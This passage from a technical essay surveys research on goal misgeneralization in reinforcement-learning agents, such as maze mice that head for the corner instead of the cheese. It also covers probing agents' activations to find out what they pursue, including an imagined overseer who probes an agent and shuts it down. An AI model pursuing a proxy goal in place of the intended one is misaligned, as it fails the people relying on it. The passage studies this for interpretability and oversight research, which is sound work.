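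In CoinRun, by contrast, placing the coin randomly in 2% of the levels greatly reduced misgeneralization. A plausible reason for the difference is that when the cheese is confined to a small region, the corner still indicates roughly where it is. The mouse can head for the corner and look for the cheese once it gets close. With the discount factor of 0.999 used in training, each extra step reduces the reward by only about 0.1%, and a ten-step detour reduces it by about 1%. Training therefore gives the mouse little incentive to consider the cheese's location from the start.

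### Rare mazes with the cheese elsewhere

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of training mazes in which the cheese was placed at random instead of in the top left corner. The share ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Nearly all of the mazes with randomly placed cheese are distinguishing levels, in which a mouse can pursue the corner at the expense of the cheese. Each maze measures 13 × 13 squares, and each square has a 25% chance of being a wall. The agent sees three grids of zeros and ones, which mark the walls, the mouse and the cheese.

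Standard training draws new mazes from a fixed mixture. The alternative is to choose mazes by regret, which is the amount by which a policy falls short of the best possible return in a level:

G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

where the maximum is over all policies π′. A mouse that sits in the corner while the cheese is elsewhere has high regret. A part of the training program called the adversary looks for such levels and has the agent practise on them, so rare levels come up more often.

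In theory this solves the problem. Because the policy sees the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in each level, and therefore loses at most ε in deployment, whatever the mixture of levels. Unlike Theorem 1, this result doesn't depend on α, the share of distinguishing training levels. However, the proof assumes an adversary that can choose any level, and a real adversary has to find the high-regret levels first.

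Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried two adversaries. The simpler one stores 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and replays them. The other, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of stored levels by adding or removing walls and moving the mouse's starting square. Both need an estimate of the best possible return in a level, which came from either the agent's best result so far in that level or an exact shortest-path calculation.

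| Training method | Share of distinguishing levels at which agents pursued the cheese |
|---|---|
| Standard training | about 10% |
| All the regret-based methods | 1%, and less for some |
| ACCEL with exact regret | every positive share tested, down to 0.001% |
| ACCEL with edits that can also move the cheese | even 0% |

The last row also needs decorrelated data, which the edits supply by producing mazes with the cheese away from the corner. Regret-based training also failed in one case where standard training did better. In a harder game with keys and chests, ACCEL failed when it estimated the best possible return from past results.

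The researchers checked that the failures were cases of goal misgeneralization. The agents that missed the cheese still did well when it was in the corner, and when it was elsewhere they still reached the corner. To see where each agent failed, the researchers tested it in 122 mazes with identical walls and a different cheese position in each. As the share of distinguishing levels grew or the method improved, agents went for the cheese in more of the positions, but they still ignored it in some. An average over all positions doesn't show that an agent can pursue the cheese in one part of the maze and ignore it in another.

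The variant with a dish as the proxy shows that the form of the input can favour a proxy. In the main experiments, six of the agent's input grids marked the dish and one marked the cheese. When the researchers cut the six to one, even standard training became fairly robust at small shares of distinguishing levels. The extra copies seem to have had a similar effect to the wall's larger amplitude in the constructed example, although they affected what the agent learned to pursue rather than what a probe learned to read.

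Longer training helped a little in the dish game. At a share of 0.1%, agents under standard training gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps, which fits Theorem 1 if longer training lowers the tolerance ε. At lower shares, they still did worse than most regret-based methods even after 1.5 billion steps.

All these results concern behaviour, which cannot show whether the network of a mouse that walks past the cheese still locates it.

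### Three networks and two kinds of probe

In *High-level interpretability* (2023), Colognese and Jozdien trained probes on three networks with the same architecture:

- The cheese network, from Langosco and colleagues, trained with the cheese in the top-right 15 × 15 region. It reaches the cheese fairly consistently in mazes of up to 25 × 25 squares.
- The corner network, from the same source, trained with the cheese always in the corner square. It goes to the corner and ignores the cheese.
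- An untrained network with random weights.

The cheese network's training was only partly decorrelated. In mazes of up to 15 × 15 squares the region covers the whole maze, but in the largest mazes it covers only 225 of the 625 squares, all towards the corner. The network's behaviour suggests that partial decorrelation was enough.

Turner and colleagues (2023) describe the architecture in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*. They studied another network from the same series and found channels that track the cheese's position. The input is a 64 × 64 pixel colour picture of the whole maze. It passes through fifteen convolutional layers, with dense layers only at the end. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations. A convolutional layer computes each activation from a small neighbourhood in the previous layer, so information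 about an object spreads only gradually from the object's place in the picture.

Colognese and Jozdien were looking for the network's objective, by which they mean the criterion it uses to select actions that lead to its target. They reasoned that a mouse heading for the cheese needs the cheese's location to choose its path, so that location should be readable wherever the network selects actions. They couldn't determine which layers do this, but guessed the middle and later ones, since the early layers probably handle perception. They predicted that the cheese's location would be easier to read from those layers in the cheese network than in the other two.

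They used two kinds of linear probe. A **full-image probe** takes all the activations of one or more channels as a single list and predicts a number, such as the cheese's horizontal position. Its score is the coefficient of determination,

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average)

which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average and negative for anything worse. The constructed coin probe, which had a mean squared error of 1.62 on a coin position with variance 1, would score −0.62.

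A **convolutional probe** predicts whether the cheese is at a given grid position from the channel activations at that position, using the same weights at every position. The score is the mean accuracy, with 0.5 as the chance level. Since the cheese occupies only one or a few positions, a probe that always predicted "no cheese" would be right more than 95% of the time on a 16 × 16 grid. A chance level of 0.5 therefore implies that positions with and without cheese count equally in the score.

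On the middle layer, which has 128 channels, a full-image probe using all of them has 128 × 256 = 32,768 weights to fit, and Colognese and Jozdien typically had 1,500 pictures to train it on. Such a probe could fit its training pictures perfectly by chance and still do badly on new ones. A convolutional probe on the same layer has 128 weights and gets 256 examples from each picture, or 384,000 in all.

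But the convolutional probe can find the cheese only if the information is still at the cheese's position. If a later layer has converted the location into something like "go left" and stored it around the mouse, the convolutional probe will miss it, even though the cheese still determines the action. A full-image probe could in principle detect some of that information.

### The results by layer

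As predicted, the probes in the middle and later layers located the cheese better in the cheese network than in the corner network or the untrained one.

The convolutional probes did best in the early and middle layers. Colognese and Jozdien explain this by the order in which the network processes the image. Early layers pick out low-level features such as the paths, some middle channels mark the positions of objects, and later channels seem to represent something closer to a direction of movement. Colognese and Jozdien say they had not thought much about the full-image results, though these could show whether the later layers lose the cheese's location or only store it in another form.

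The untrained network also scored above 0.5 with the convolutional probes, although it had never received a reward. Convolution with random weights still keeps things in place. A patch of yellow pixels produces different activations from a patch of path or wall, and it produces them at the corresponding position in the next layer. The network also has residual connections, which add a block's input to its output:

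output = x + f(x)

With random weights, f is useless, but the residual connections pass x through unchanged. The scores rose sharply at the layers just after x is added back. Each group of residual blocks begins with a convolution and a pooling step that shrinks the grid, so the connections carry an altered version of the original picture, but it retains enough information for a linear probe to find the cheese.

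A score of 0.7 on a trained network, for example, would therefore mean little by itself. The untrained-network baseline, which is the same kind of probe on a network with random weights, shows how much of the score comes from the architecture and the picture alone. For the same reason, a probe's score measures how easily a simple probe can extract information from a layer, not how much information the layer contains. Colognese and Jozdien had first assumed it measured the amount of information, until a reader corrected them.

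The corner network is an even better control than the untrained one. Training in mazes might make a network better at detecting objects in general, which would raise the cheese score above the untrained baseline even if the cheese didn't matter to the agent. The corner network was also trained in mazes with cheese, and there the cheese marked the square that gave the reward. The cheese network's higher score than the corner network's is therefore better evidence that the cheese's location stays readable because the agent needs it. The evidence is still weak, since there was only one network of each kind and two training runs can differ by chance. Colognese and Jozdien call the experiments initial exploration, not a rigorous analysis.

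### A red gem as a control object

The second experiment uses only the cheese network and compares probe scores for different objects. Colognese and Jozdien added a red gem to mazes with randomly placed cheese. The mouse needs to know its own location and the cheese's, but it can ignore the gem. As they predicted, scores were high for the mouse and the cheese, especially in the middle and later layers, and low for the gem.

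They point out that a convolutional probe on the input itself already found the gem less reliably than the cheese. Such a probe has only three colour values per pixel to work with, so it scores badly on objects whose colours resemble their surroundings. The gem's low score in later layers might then mean only that it was hard to see from the start. But the mouse was even harder to find in the input, and probes on later layers found it easily.

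That reply depends on what the mouse probe was reading. The mouse starts at the bottom left of every maze. When Colognese and Jozdien describe how to use these same results to detect an objective, they have the mouse take one step, record the activations and start again with a new maze. If the pictures were made this way, the mouse was always at or next to the bottom-left corner, and a probe could score well by finding that corner, because the mouse and the corner would coincide in the data. Running the probe on mazes with the mouse placed at random squares would settle which one it reads.

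They give a better answer by comparing the gem's score across networks, which holds the difficulty of seeing the gem constant. The cheese was more readable in the cheese network than in the untrained one, while the gem was about equally readable in both. So training improved access to the cheese but had no comparable effect for the gem.

It is less certain that this happened because the gem is irrelevant, since the gem was also new. The network had trained in mazes with cheese and had no reason to develop filters for red gems, so it may have failed to pass on the gem's location only because it had never learned to detect gems. A fairer control would be an object that appeared at a random place in every training maze and earned no reward. If that object's location also faded in the later layers, irrelevance would be the natural explanation. Colognese and Jozdien mention that their method worked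 to some extent with an unfamiliar yellow star, but a yellow star may look enough like cheese for the same filters to respond.

### Which question the probes answered

Colognese and Jozdien trained and tested their probes on pictures of different mazes with varied object locations. These data were decorrelated, so every cheese probe in the study was a reference probe. All the probes were trained on the same kind of data, although the three networks differ in what the agent had been trained on.

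The study therefore tests whether training an agent to pursue the cheese preserves the cheese's location in its later layers. Such training seems to preserve it, and training on fully coincident mazes preserves it less well. This agrees with the image classifier experiments, where a network sometimes lost a feature that its training never required, and with the CoinRun result, where the helper could not easily track the coin from the agent's last layers.

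The results from the three networks don't show whether a probe trained only on mazes with the cheese in the corner would find the cheese elsewhere. Finding out would require training such a probe, which would be an easy experiment to add. In every training picture, the cheese would be where the top and right outer walls meet, so a convolutional probe could learn to recognize either the cheese or the corner. Testing the probe on mazes with the cheese at random squares would show which one it had learned.

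All three networks would be useful here too, with the cheese network as the control. If the coincident probe found the cheese in the cheese network and the corner in the corner network, then training would have changed which feature is easier to read, and the probe would be evidence of what each agent pursues. The untrained network would show which feature the probe finds without training that favours either.

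A full-image probe would be a poor choice for this experiment. If all the training mazes had the same size, the cheese would always have the same coordinates, and the probe could always output those coordinates without using the activations. If the mazes varied in size, the probe could learn to read their size, which determines where the corner is.

The distinction matters for the overseer that Colognese and Jozdien imagine, who pauses an agent after one action, probes it for the cheese and the gem, and shuts it down if the gem scores higher. To train these probes, the overseer needs pictures in which the two objects vary independently. But anyone who can make such mazes can usually let the mouse run and see where it goes. The probe has an advantage if running the agent would be dangerous, since computing activations for a picture does not require carrying out the action. If the overseer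 has only the original coincident mazes, the study gives no reason to expect the probe to work.

### The corner itself

Even with good data, the method requires the overseer to know the candidate targets in advance, and a high score for the cheese doesn't distinguish an agent that seeks cheese from one that avoids it, since both must represent its location.

It also fails to identify the target of the corner network, the only one of the three that had learned the wrong goal. Colognese and Jozdien tried to measure how well each network tracked the location of the top right corner, and found that all of them tracked it, including the untrained one. The outline of the maze shows where the corner is, so a probe can find it in any layer that preserves a rough copy of the picture. The cheese had stood out because training changed how readable it was, but training made no such difference for the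 corner. The overseer could at most have learned from a low cheese score that this agent was not pursuing the cheese.

Colognese and Jozdien say it is unclear how the corner network represents "top-right", if it does at all. They had expected information that changes from maze to maze, such as the position of the cheese, to be easier to detect than information that stays fixed. A mouse might also reach the corner through a general preference for going up and right, much as the CoinRun actor went right without stopping at the wall. That policy would need information about which way the paths lead, but not the corner's coordinates. Colognese and Jozdien suggest trying the attribution methods that Hilton and colleagues used on CoinRun, which would not require a label for the corner.

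## Baseline probes on the raw observation, and the Sokoban agent

The corner was readable in all three maze networks because the picture shows where it is, and the same can happen with any label that the input determines. A probe may read the label from a copy of the input left in the activations, or compute it from that copy. In either case, a high score is weak evidence of what the agent itself has worked out.

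The raw-observation baseline checks for this. If the same kind of probe scores equally well on the input, the network hasn't made the label any easier to read. The comparison works best with a label that the picture doesn't show, such as where the agent is about to go. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used such labels to test whether an agent with no built-in model of its game plans ahead.

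### Labels from the agent's future

The game was Sokoban, in which the player pushes four boxes onto four target squares on an 8 × 8 board with walls. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The agent receives seven numbers for each square, one for each thing that can be there: a wall, empty floor, an empty target, a box on or off a target, and the player on or off a target. The number for what is on the square is 1 and the others are 0.

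The network has three recurrent layers, which carry activations from one move to the next. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is an 8 × 8 grid that matches the board. The network runs through all its layers three times before every move, and each run is called a tick. After 250 million steps of training, the agent solved 97.3% of unseen levels.

Bush and colleagues gave every square two labels:

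- **Agent direction** is the direction from which the agent will next enter the square.
- **Box direction** is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

Each label is up, down, left, right or never. The researchers could fill in the labels only after an episode ended, because each label depends on what the agent went on to do.

The probes were trained on about 106,600 board positions from 3,000 episodes of the trained agent, and tested on about 25,700 positions from another 1,000 episodes on different levels. A 1×1 probe predicts which of five labels a square has from the 32 activations at that square, so it has 32 × 5 = 160 weights. A 3×3 probe also reads the activations at the eight surrounding squares and has 1,440 weights. The baseline probes read the seven observed numbers per square instead of the 32 activations.

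The agent never returns to most squares, so a probe that always answered "never" would have high accuracy. Bush and colleagues therefore used macro F1. For a single class,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of the probe's answers of that class that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that it finds. Macro F1 is the plain average over the five classes. A probe that always answers "never" scores 0 on four of them, so its macro F1 is below 0.2.

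### The scores

Averaging the per-class results in the paper's appendix gives these macro F1 scores:

| Probe's input | Agent direction, 1×1 | Agent direction, 3×3 | Box direction, 1×1 | Box direction, 3×3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw observation | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The 1×1 baseline does hardly better than a constant answer. Its only input is which of seven things is on the square, so it amounts to a lookup table with seven entries. It never answers up, down or left. Its scores suggest that it answers "right" for boxes off their targets and "never" for almost everything else. This is reasonable because a box off its target will almost certainly move, but its square doesn't show which way.

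Widening the patch from 1×1 to 3×3 doubles the baseline's score, because the patch then includes the neighbouring squares, which rule out some moves. If there is a wall to the left of a box, for example, the agent can't push the box left into the wall, and it can't push it right because it would have to stand where the wall is.

The same widening adds only 0.01 to 0.08 to the probes on activations. Patches of 5×5 and 7×7 gave the same pattern. Each convolution carries information one square further, and the network applies nine in a row before every move, enough to cross the board. The activations at one square can therefore already depend on distant walls and boxes. Bush and colleagues concluded that the agent stores its plan for a square at that square.

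Part of this contrast is a ceiling effect, since a probe at 0.87 has less room to improve than one at 0.25. In layers 1 and 3, the wider patch closes about half the gap between the 1×1 probe's score on box direction and a perfect score. The evidence that the plan is stored square by square is strongest in layer 2, where the 1×1 probe already scores 0.93.

The baseline is also at a disadvantage because it reads at most a small patch of the board, while the activations at one square may summarize all of it. Some of the gap could therefore come from the network gathering information from the rest of the board without planning. Another experiment makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave the network 15 extra ticks, and the probes' scores rose over those ticks. The board didn't change during that time,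 so new information from the observation can't explain the improvement.

Bush and colleagues also used a baseline to test whether the agent plans by storing a list of moves, such as left, left, up, right. They trained probes on a layer's activations for the whole board to predict the agent's action 1 to 10 steps ahead. These probes had 10,240 weights, 64 times as many as the 1×1 probes, but only slightly outperformed baseline probes trained on the whole observation. The researchers concluded that the agent doesn't represent its plan as a timed list of actions.

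### Interventions on the plan

To find out whether the agent uses the directions that the probes read, Bush and colleagues edited the activations. A 1×1 probe has 32 weights for each class k, written w_k, and its score for that class is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. The edit adds those weights to the activations g at a square:

g′ = g + w_k

This raises the probe's score for class k. If the agent uses the same information to choose its route, its behaviour should change to match.

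The researchers designed boards with a short and a long route for the agent to walk to the boxes, and others with a short and a long route for pushing a box to a target. Rotations and reflections brought the total to 200 boards of each type. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with random weights of similar size.

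| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random edits to the agent's route succeeded surprisingly often, and their success rates had standard deviations of more than 30 percentage points. Some random disturbances on the short route were evidently enough to send the agent the other way. The probe weights worked much more reliably, so the directions the probes found influence the agent's route.

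*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studied another network of the same design and tested edits to it on standard hard levels. The edit raised the chosen direction's score to a fixed level and set the others to zero.

| Probe | F1 | Edit changed the action as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4% | 49.3% |
| Agent direction | 72.3% | 7.1% |
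| Which box the agent moves next | 74.2% | 5.5% |

The box-direction figure rises to 82.5% if an edit counts as successful when any of the three alternative directions works. The other two probes scored respectably but had little influence on behaviour, so a probe's score is a poor guide to whether the agent uses what the probe reads.

The weak result for agent direction seems to conflict with the 90% or more that Bush and colleagues reported. The most likely reason is that Bush and colleagues changed all the squares along the short route at every step, while Taufeeque and colleagues changed only the current square. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the plan stored at the other squares contradicted their edit. They also used harder boards. The two groups agree that the network has a plan that affects its actions, but disagree about whether it compares alternative plans. Bush and colleagues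 think it does, because the decoded plans change when a route turns out to be blocked. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a representation of each plan's value and found none.

Later work supports the idea that the plan is stored square by square. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced the plan in a Sokoban network to particular channels, each assigned to a direction. High activation at a square in one of these channels means a box there will move in the channel's direction.

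### The input always contains at least as much information

It may seem odd that a probe can do better on activations than on the observation from which the network computed them. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, says that computation cannot add information. For an input X, a label Y and any function t,

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Nora Belrose used this argument to correct Colognese and Jozdien: if probe scores measured mutual information, no layer could ever beat the raw picture.

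For a recurrent network, X has to include all the observations so far, because the activations also depend on earlier ones. Sokoban has no randomness, and the trained agent always takes the action it scores highest, so anyone with the network's weights, the past observations and unlimited computing power could simulate the rest of the episode and fill in every label. In the sense of mutual information, the input therefore already contains the complete plan, and the activations cannot contain more information about it than the input does.

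*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* applied the inequality to language models in 2020. It proposes comparing a representation with a simpler function of itself, such as one that keeps a word's identity and drops its context. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, read the paper as concluding that probing isn't meaningful. They concluded instead from the inequality that mutual information is the wrong thing to measure.

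The alternative is to count only the information that a limited reader can use. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the difference with encrypted messages. An encrypted message has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the decrypted text, but a reader who can't break the code can't use it, so decryption creates usable information for that reader.

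To define this, let V be the set of predictors the reader may use, for example all linear probes. Each predictor f assigns a probability f[x](y) to every label y after reading x. The uncertainty that remains for the best predictor in V is

H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[x](y)]

where E is the average over the data and "inf" means the lowest value that predictors in V can reach or approach. The usable information is the reduction from the uncertainty without any input:

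I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

Usable information equals ordinary mutual information if V, the set of allowed predictors, contains every possible function. If V contains linear predictors with Gaussian errors of fixed variance, usable information is proportional to R² times the variance of the label. The full-image probes in the maze study therefore measured a form of usable information.

As an invented example, suppose a Sokoban agent pushes a box left if exactly one of two distant gates is open, and right otherwise. Let u and v be 1 for an open gate and 0 for a closed one, with all four combinations equally common. A linear probe on u and v can do no better than give each direction a probability of one half, so it has 0 bits of usable information. Now suppose a layer also computes m = u × v, which is 1 if both gates are open. The sum

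u + v − 2m

is 1 for a left push and 0 for a right push. The same kind of probe now has a full bit of usable information, although m adds nothing that u and v did not already determine.

The result therefore depends on the choice of V. A rich enough family of probes could compute m itself and erase the difference between input and activations. Richer families also need more data, because the error bound that Xu and colleagues proved grows with the complexity of V and shrinks with the number of examples. But a restricted family can miss information the network holds in a complicated form, as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out for representations that encode a label in a highly nonlinear way.

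### What activations add to a baseline

Bush and colleagues compared two separate probes, one on activations and one on observations. Subtracting one score from the other can miss information that is in the activations but not in the observation. Suppose a label combines two independent yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to be yes or no. The observation reveals only the first and the activations reveal only the second. Each probe then gets 1 bit of usable information about the label, so the difference is 0.

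Hewitt and colleagues solve this with conditional probing. Write B for the baseline input, A for the activations, and [B; A] for the two joined into one list. The measure is

score of a probe on [B; A] − score of a probe on [B; 0]

where the zeros fill the places of the activations. In the example this is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. If the score is the average log-probability of the correct label, the difference estimates the conditional usable information,

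I_V(A → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, A)

For linear probes, this quantity is always at least as large as the difference I_V(A → Y) − I_V(B → Y), because a probe that receives both inputs can set its weights on B to zero. So if a probe on A clearly beats the baseline in log-probability, A also shows a gain under conditional probing. If the two tie, we need to train the joint probe to find out whether A adds information to B.

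Hewitt and colleagues tried the method on ELMo, a language model with one layer that represents each word by itself and two that also use the context. With the word layer as the baseline, the ordinary difference for parts of speech fell from 0.20 bits in the first context layer to 0.16 in the second, while the conditional measure fell only from 0.22 to 0.20. About half the apparent loss came from the word itself being harder to read in the second layer, not from the layer adding less from context.

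Similarly, later layers of the maze network might stop carrying an easily readable copy of the picture, and a probe for the route could then get worse even though the network's own contribution is intact. Conditional probing would separate that contribution from the loss of the picture. But a network with random weights also computes combinations such as m, so the untrained-network baseline is still necessary to test whether training produced the contribution.

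### Control tasks

A probe can also score well because it has learned the task from its own training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with a control task that gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, kept the same wherever the word appeared. These labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can get them right on new sentences only by recognizing the word and having memorized its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

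On ELMo's first context layer, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real parts of speech, but the larger one could have reached its score mostly by memorizing words.

In a board game, a probe might also memorize squares. Agents may enter certain squares from the left more often than others, and a probe that can tell which square it is reading could exploit this. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes two controls for a similar problem in language models, where a state's position in a chain of reasoning partly predicts its label. One control gives every position a fixed random label, which a probe can learn only by reading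 the position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves what position alone can predict and removes any other link between states and labels. All 50 of the study's main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

In Sokoban, the second control would shuffle the box directions at each square across different boards. Bush and colleagues relied instead on the small size of their probes, which they considered unlikely to overfit. That seems fair for the 1×1 probes, which have 160 weights shared across all squares and more than 100,000 board positions to fit.

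Selectivity can also be misleading. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new probing method scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real labels. This made it the least selective method tested by Hewitt and Liang's standard, but the paper's other experiments pointed to the opposite conclusion. *Probing via Prompting* questions whether success on a control task comes from the probe alone, since a probe that had learned the random labels by itself should succeed on any representation. A probe may instead do well on the control because the representation makes each word easy to recognize.

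### When the baseline is informative

If a label is directly visible in the observation, a probe on the raw observation and a probe on the agent's activations will both score near the maximum. In Sokoban, one of the seven numbers at each square is 1 exactly when there is a box off its target, so a linear probe on the observation could locate these boxes without error, and a probe on any layer could at best tie with it. A tie could occur whether the agent relies on the boxes' positions or ignores them.

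A label can also be too easy to predict even when it isn't visible in the observation. The clearest case is the distance probe from *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, which was almost perfect on a random projection of the goal's coordinates as well as on a learned representation. The probe didn't need the agent to have worked out distances through the maze, because the walls never changed. Each goal position therefore had a fixed set of distances, which a probe with hidden layers could learn from examples, given any input that identified the goal. With a second type of probe, a random projection even ranked above the coordinates from which it was made.

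The researchers switched to a measure that involves no training. Their exact representation of a goal g is a list of numbers φ_i(g), one for each of several landmarks a_i, giving the distance from that landmark to the goal. They estimate the distance from a state s to the goal by finding the best route through a landmark:

estimated distance = min over i of [d(a_i, s) + φ_i(g)]

where d is the true shortest-path distance. With every square as a landmark, the formula reproduced the true distances almost exactly. For a list of random numbers that merely identified the goal, the rank correlation with the true distances was 0.004. This measure distinguishes representations that a trained probe could not, but it works only for representations laid out as a list of distances. It also doesn't predict behaviour, since agents did about as well with the random lists as with the exact ones.

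Changing the maze for every example would make the task harder for a probe, because it could no longer memorize one map. In the Procgen mazes, for example, the route to the cheese depends on walls that were not in the probe's training data. A linear probe on the pixels would probably do badly. If it did, a high score on activations would mean that the network had done some of the computation.

A label based on the agent's future choice depends on the agent as well as the maze. If two routes are equally good, you can't tell from the picture which one the agent will take, although you could if you were able to simulate the agent. This makes future choices a better target than the location of a coin or a piece of cheese.

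The Sokoban agent solves 97.3% of levels, so its future box pushes usually coincide with pushes that lead to a solution. A probe might therefore read a good solution to the level instead of this agent's plan, and the raw-observation baseline wouldn't reveal the difference. Testing the probe on boards with several solutions, and on boards the agent fails to solve, would separate the two. The interventions are also relevant, because the edited agents followed a route that was neither the shortest nor the one they would otherwise have taken.

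### Passing the baseline and failing the decorrelated test

Beating the raw observation therefore doesn't show that a probe reads the feature in its name. Consider an agent trained in mazes with the cheese always in the corner, and two probes on its activations. The first predicts which way the mouse must go from its present square to reach the cheese, and its training mazes also have the cheese in the corner. The second predicts where the cheese is, and its training mazes have the cheese at random squares. The accuracies below are invented:

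| Probe | Activations, cheese in the corner | Raw picture, cheese in the corner | Activations, cheese at random | Raw picture, cheese at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction to the cheese | 95% | 55% | 50% | 40% |
| Location of the cheese | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |

In the corner mazes, the direction probe easily beats its baseline because the network has computed a path through the walls to the corner, which a linear probe on the pixels can't do. When the cheese is elsewhere, the probe still predicts the direction toward the corner, so it is right only when the routes to the corner and the cheese start the same way. The probe does read something the agent computes, but it is mislabeled as the direction to the cheese.

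The location probe finds the cheese wherever it is, so it passes the decorrelated test. But it fails the baseline comparison because a probe on the raw image does just as well, so its score is not evidence that the cheese matters to the agent.

The baseline comparison trains a second probe on the raw observations from the same mazes, whereas the decorrelated test runs the original probe on different mazes. Running the baseline on the decorrelated mazes as well helps explain why a probe fails there. If a cheese probe trained on corner mazes predicts the corner when the cheese is elsewhere, and a probe trained on the pixels of the same corner mazes does too, the training data are enough to explain the mistake.

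## Cheese-tracking and direction channels in one maze policy

The direction probe in the last example was invented, but a real maze network has some channels that fail in much the same way and others that don't. The network comes from Langosco and colleagues' series with cheese regions of different sizes, and its region measured 5 × 5 squares. Mini, Turner and colleagues studied it in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, published first as a forum post and then as a paper.

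In this network's training mazes, the cheese and the corner did not fully coincide. The mouse starts in the bottom left, and the routes to the cheese and the corner are usually the same until the last few squares. A mouse that went to the corner and stayed there would often have missed the cheese. Turner points out in the discussion under the forum post that going to the corner therefore never earned the full training reward, so the network had to learn something about the cheese as well.

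### When the mouse goes for the cheese

These mazes have no loops, so the routes from the start to the cheese and to the corner are the same until they split. The square where they split is the decision square. A maze has no decision square if the cheese lies on the route to the corner.

Mini and colleagues ran the agent once in each of 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and had the cheese outside the 5 × 5 region. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so a forecaster who always guesses "cheese" is right 71.4% of the time. They then fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, to three distances:

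| Distances the regression used | Accuracy on held-out mazes |
|---|---|
| None (always guess "cheese") | 71.4% |
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without the straight line from cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| Without the steps from decision square to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without the straight line from decision square to cheese | 81.7% |

All three distances had negative weights, so the mouse is less likely to reach cheese that is farther away by any of them. The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most. In one of the team's examples, the mouse takes a four-square detour to reach cheese near the corner, while in another it doesn't take a two-square detour to reach cheese farther from the corner.

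The effect of straight-line distance is odd for an agent trained on discounted reward, since the discount depends only on the number of steps. Mini and colleagues take it as a sign that visual closeness to the cheese triggers the pursuit. But the two distances from the decision square to the cheese are strongly correlated, so the regression, like a probe trained on coincident data, can divide the weight between them in many ways. Their first analysis included a fourth distance whose weight had an implausible sign, which they later concluded was an artefact. The weights of the three distances in the table kept their signs over 2,000 random splits of the data. They are confident about the effect of the number of steps and more cautious about that of straight-line distance.

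The agent does not pursue the same target in every maze. It is competent at reaching both the cheese and the corner region, and the maze's layout largely determines which one it goes to. This makes it a useful test case, because a researcher can compare mazes where the same network goes to the cheese with mazes where it walks past the cheese.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

One of the researchers noticed that channel 55, one of 128 in the layer about halfway through the network, had positive activations where the cheese was and negative ones elsewhere. When the cheese moved, the positive patch moved with it. The team moved the cheese around, watched all 128 channels, and found eleven that followed it.

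The researchers did not train a probe, but moving the cheese is still a decorrelated test. The eleven channels marked the cheese even in these pictures, where it was far from the corner.

To test whether the policy uses these channels, Mini and colleagues replaced the activations of all eleven with those from another maze. They hypothesized that the channels influence behaviour only by representing the cheese's position. If so, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should not change the policy's action, even if the walls differ, but activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere often should.

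They tested this at the decision squares of 200 mazes:

| Where the cheese was in the other maze | Likeliest action changed |
|---|---|
| A different place | 40% |
| The same place | 11% |

Some of the 40% could be due to something other than the cheese's position. The other maze also has different walls, and the swap combines eleven channels from one maze with 117 from another, which never happens in normal use. The same-placement swap introduces both of these differences but leaves the cheese where it was, so it estimates how often the action changes for reasons other than the cheese's position, much as invisible coins showed how often a CoinRun agent picks up coins by accident. The 29 percentage points left after subtracting that estimate are the evidence that the cheese's position matters.

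The 11% also counts against the strict version of the hypothesis. Either the eleven channels carry some other information that the policy uses, or the mixture itself disturbs the network. There is no reason to expect the 40% to be near 100%, because a new cheese position often lies in the same direction from the decision square as the old one, and a mouse that was heading for the corner may keep going there.

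### How far to trust the swaps

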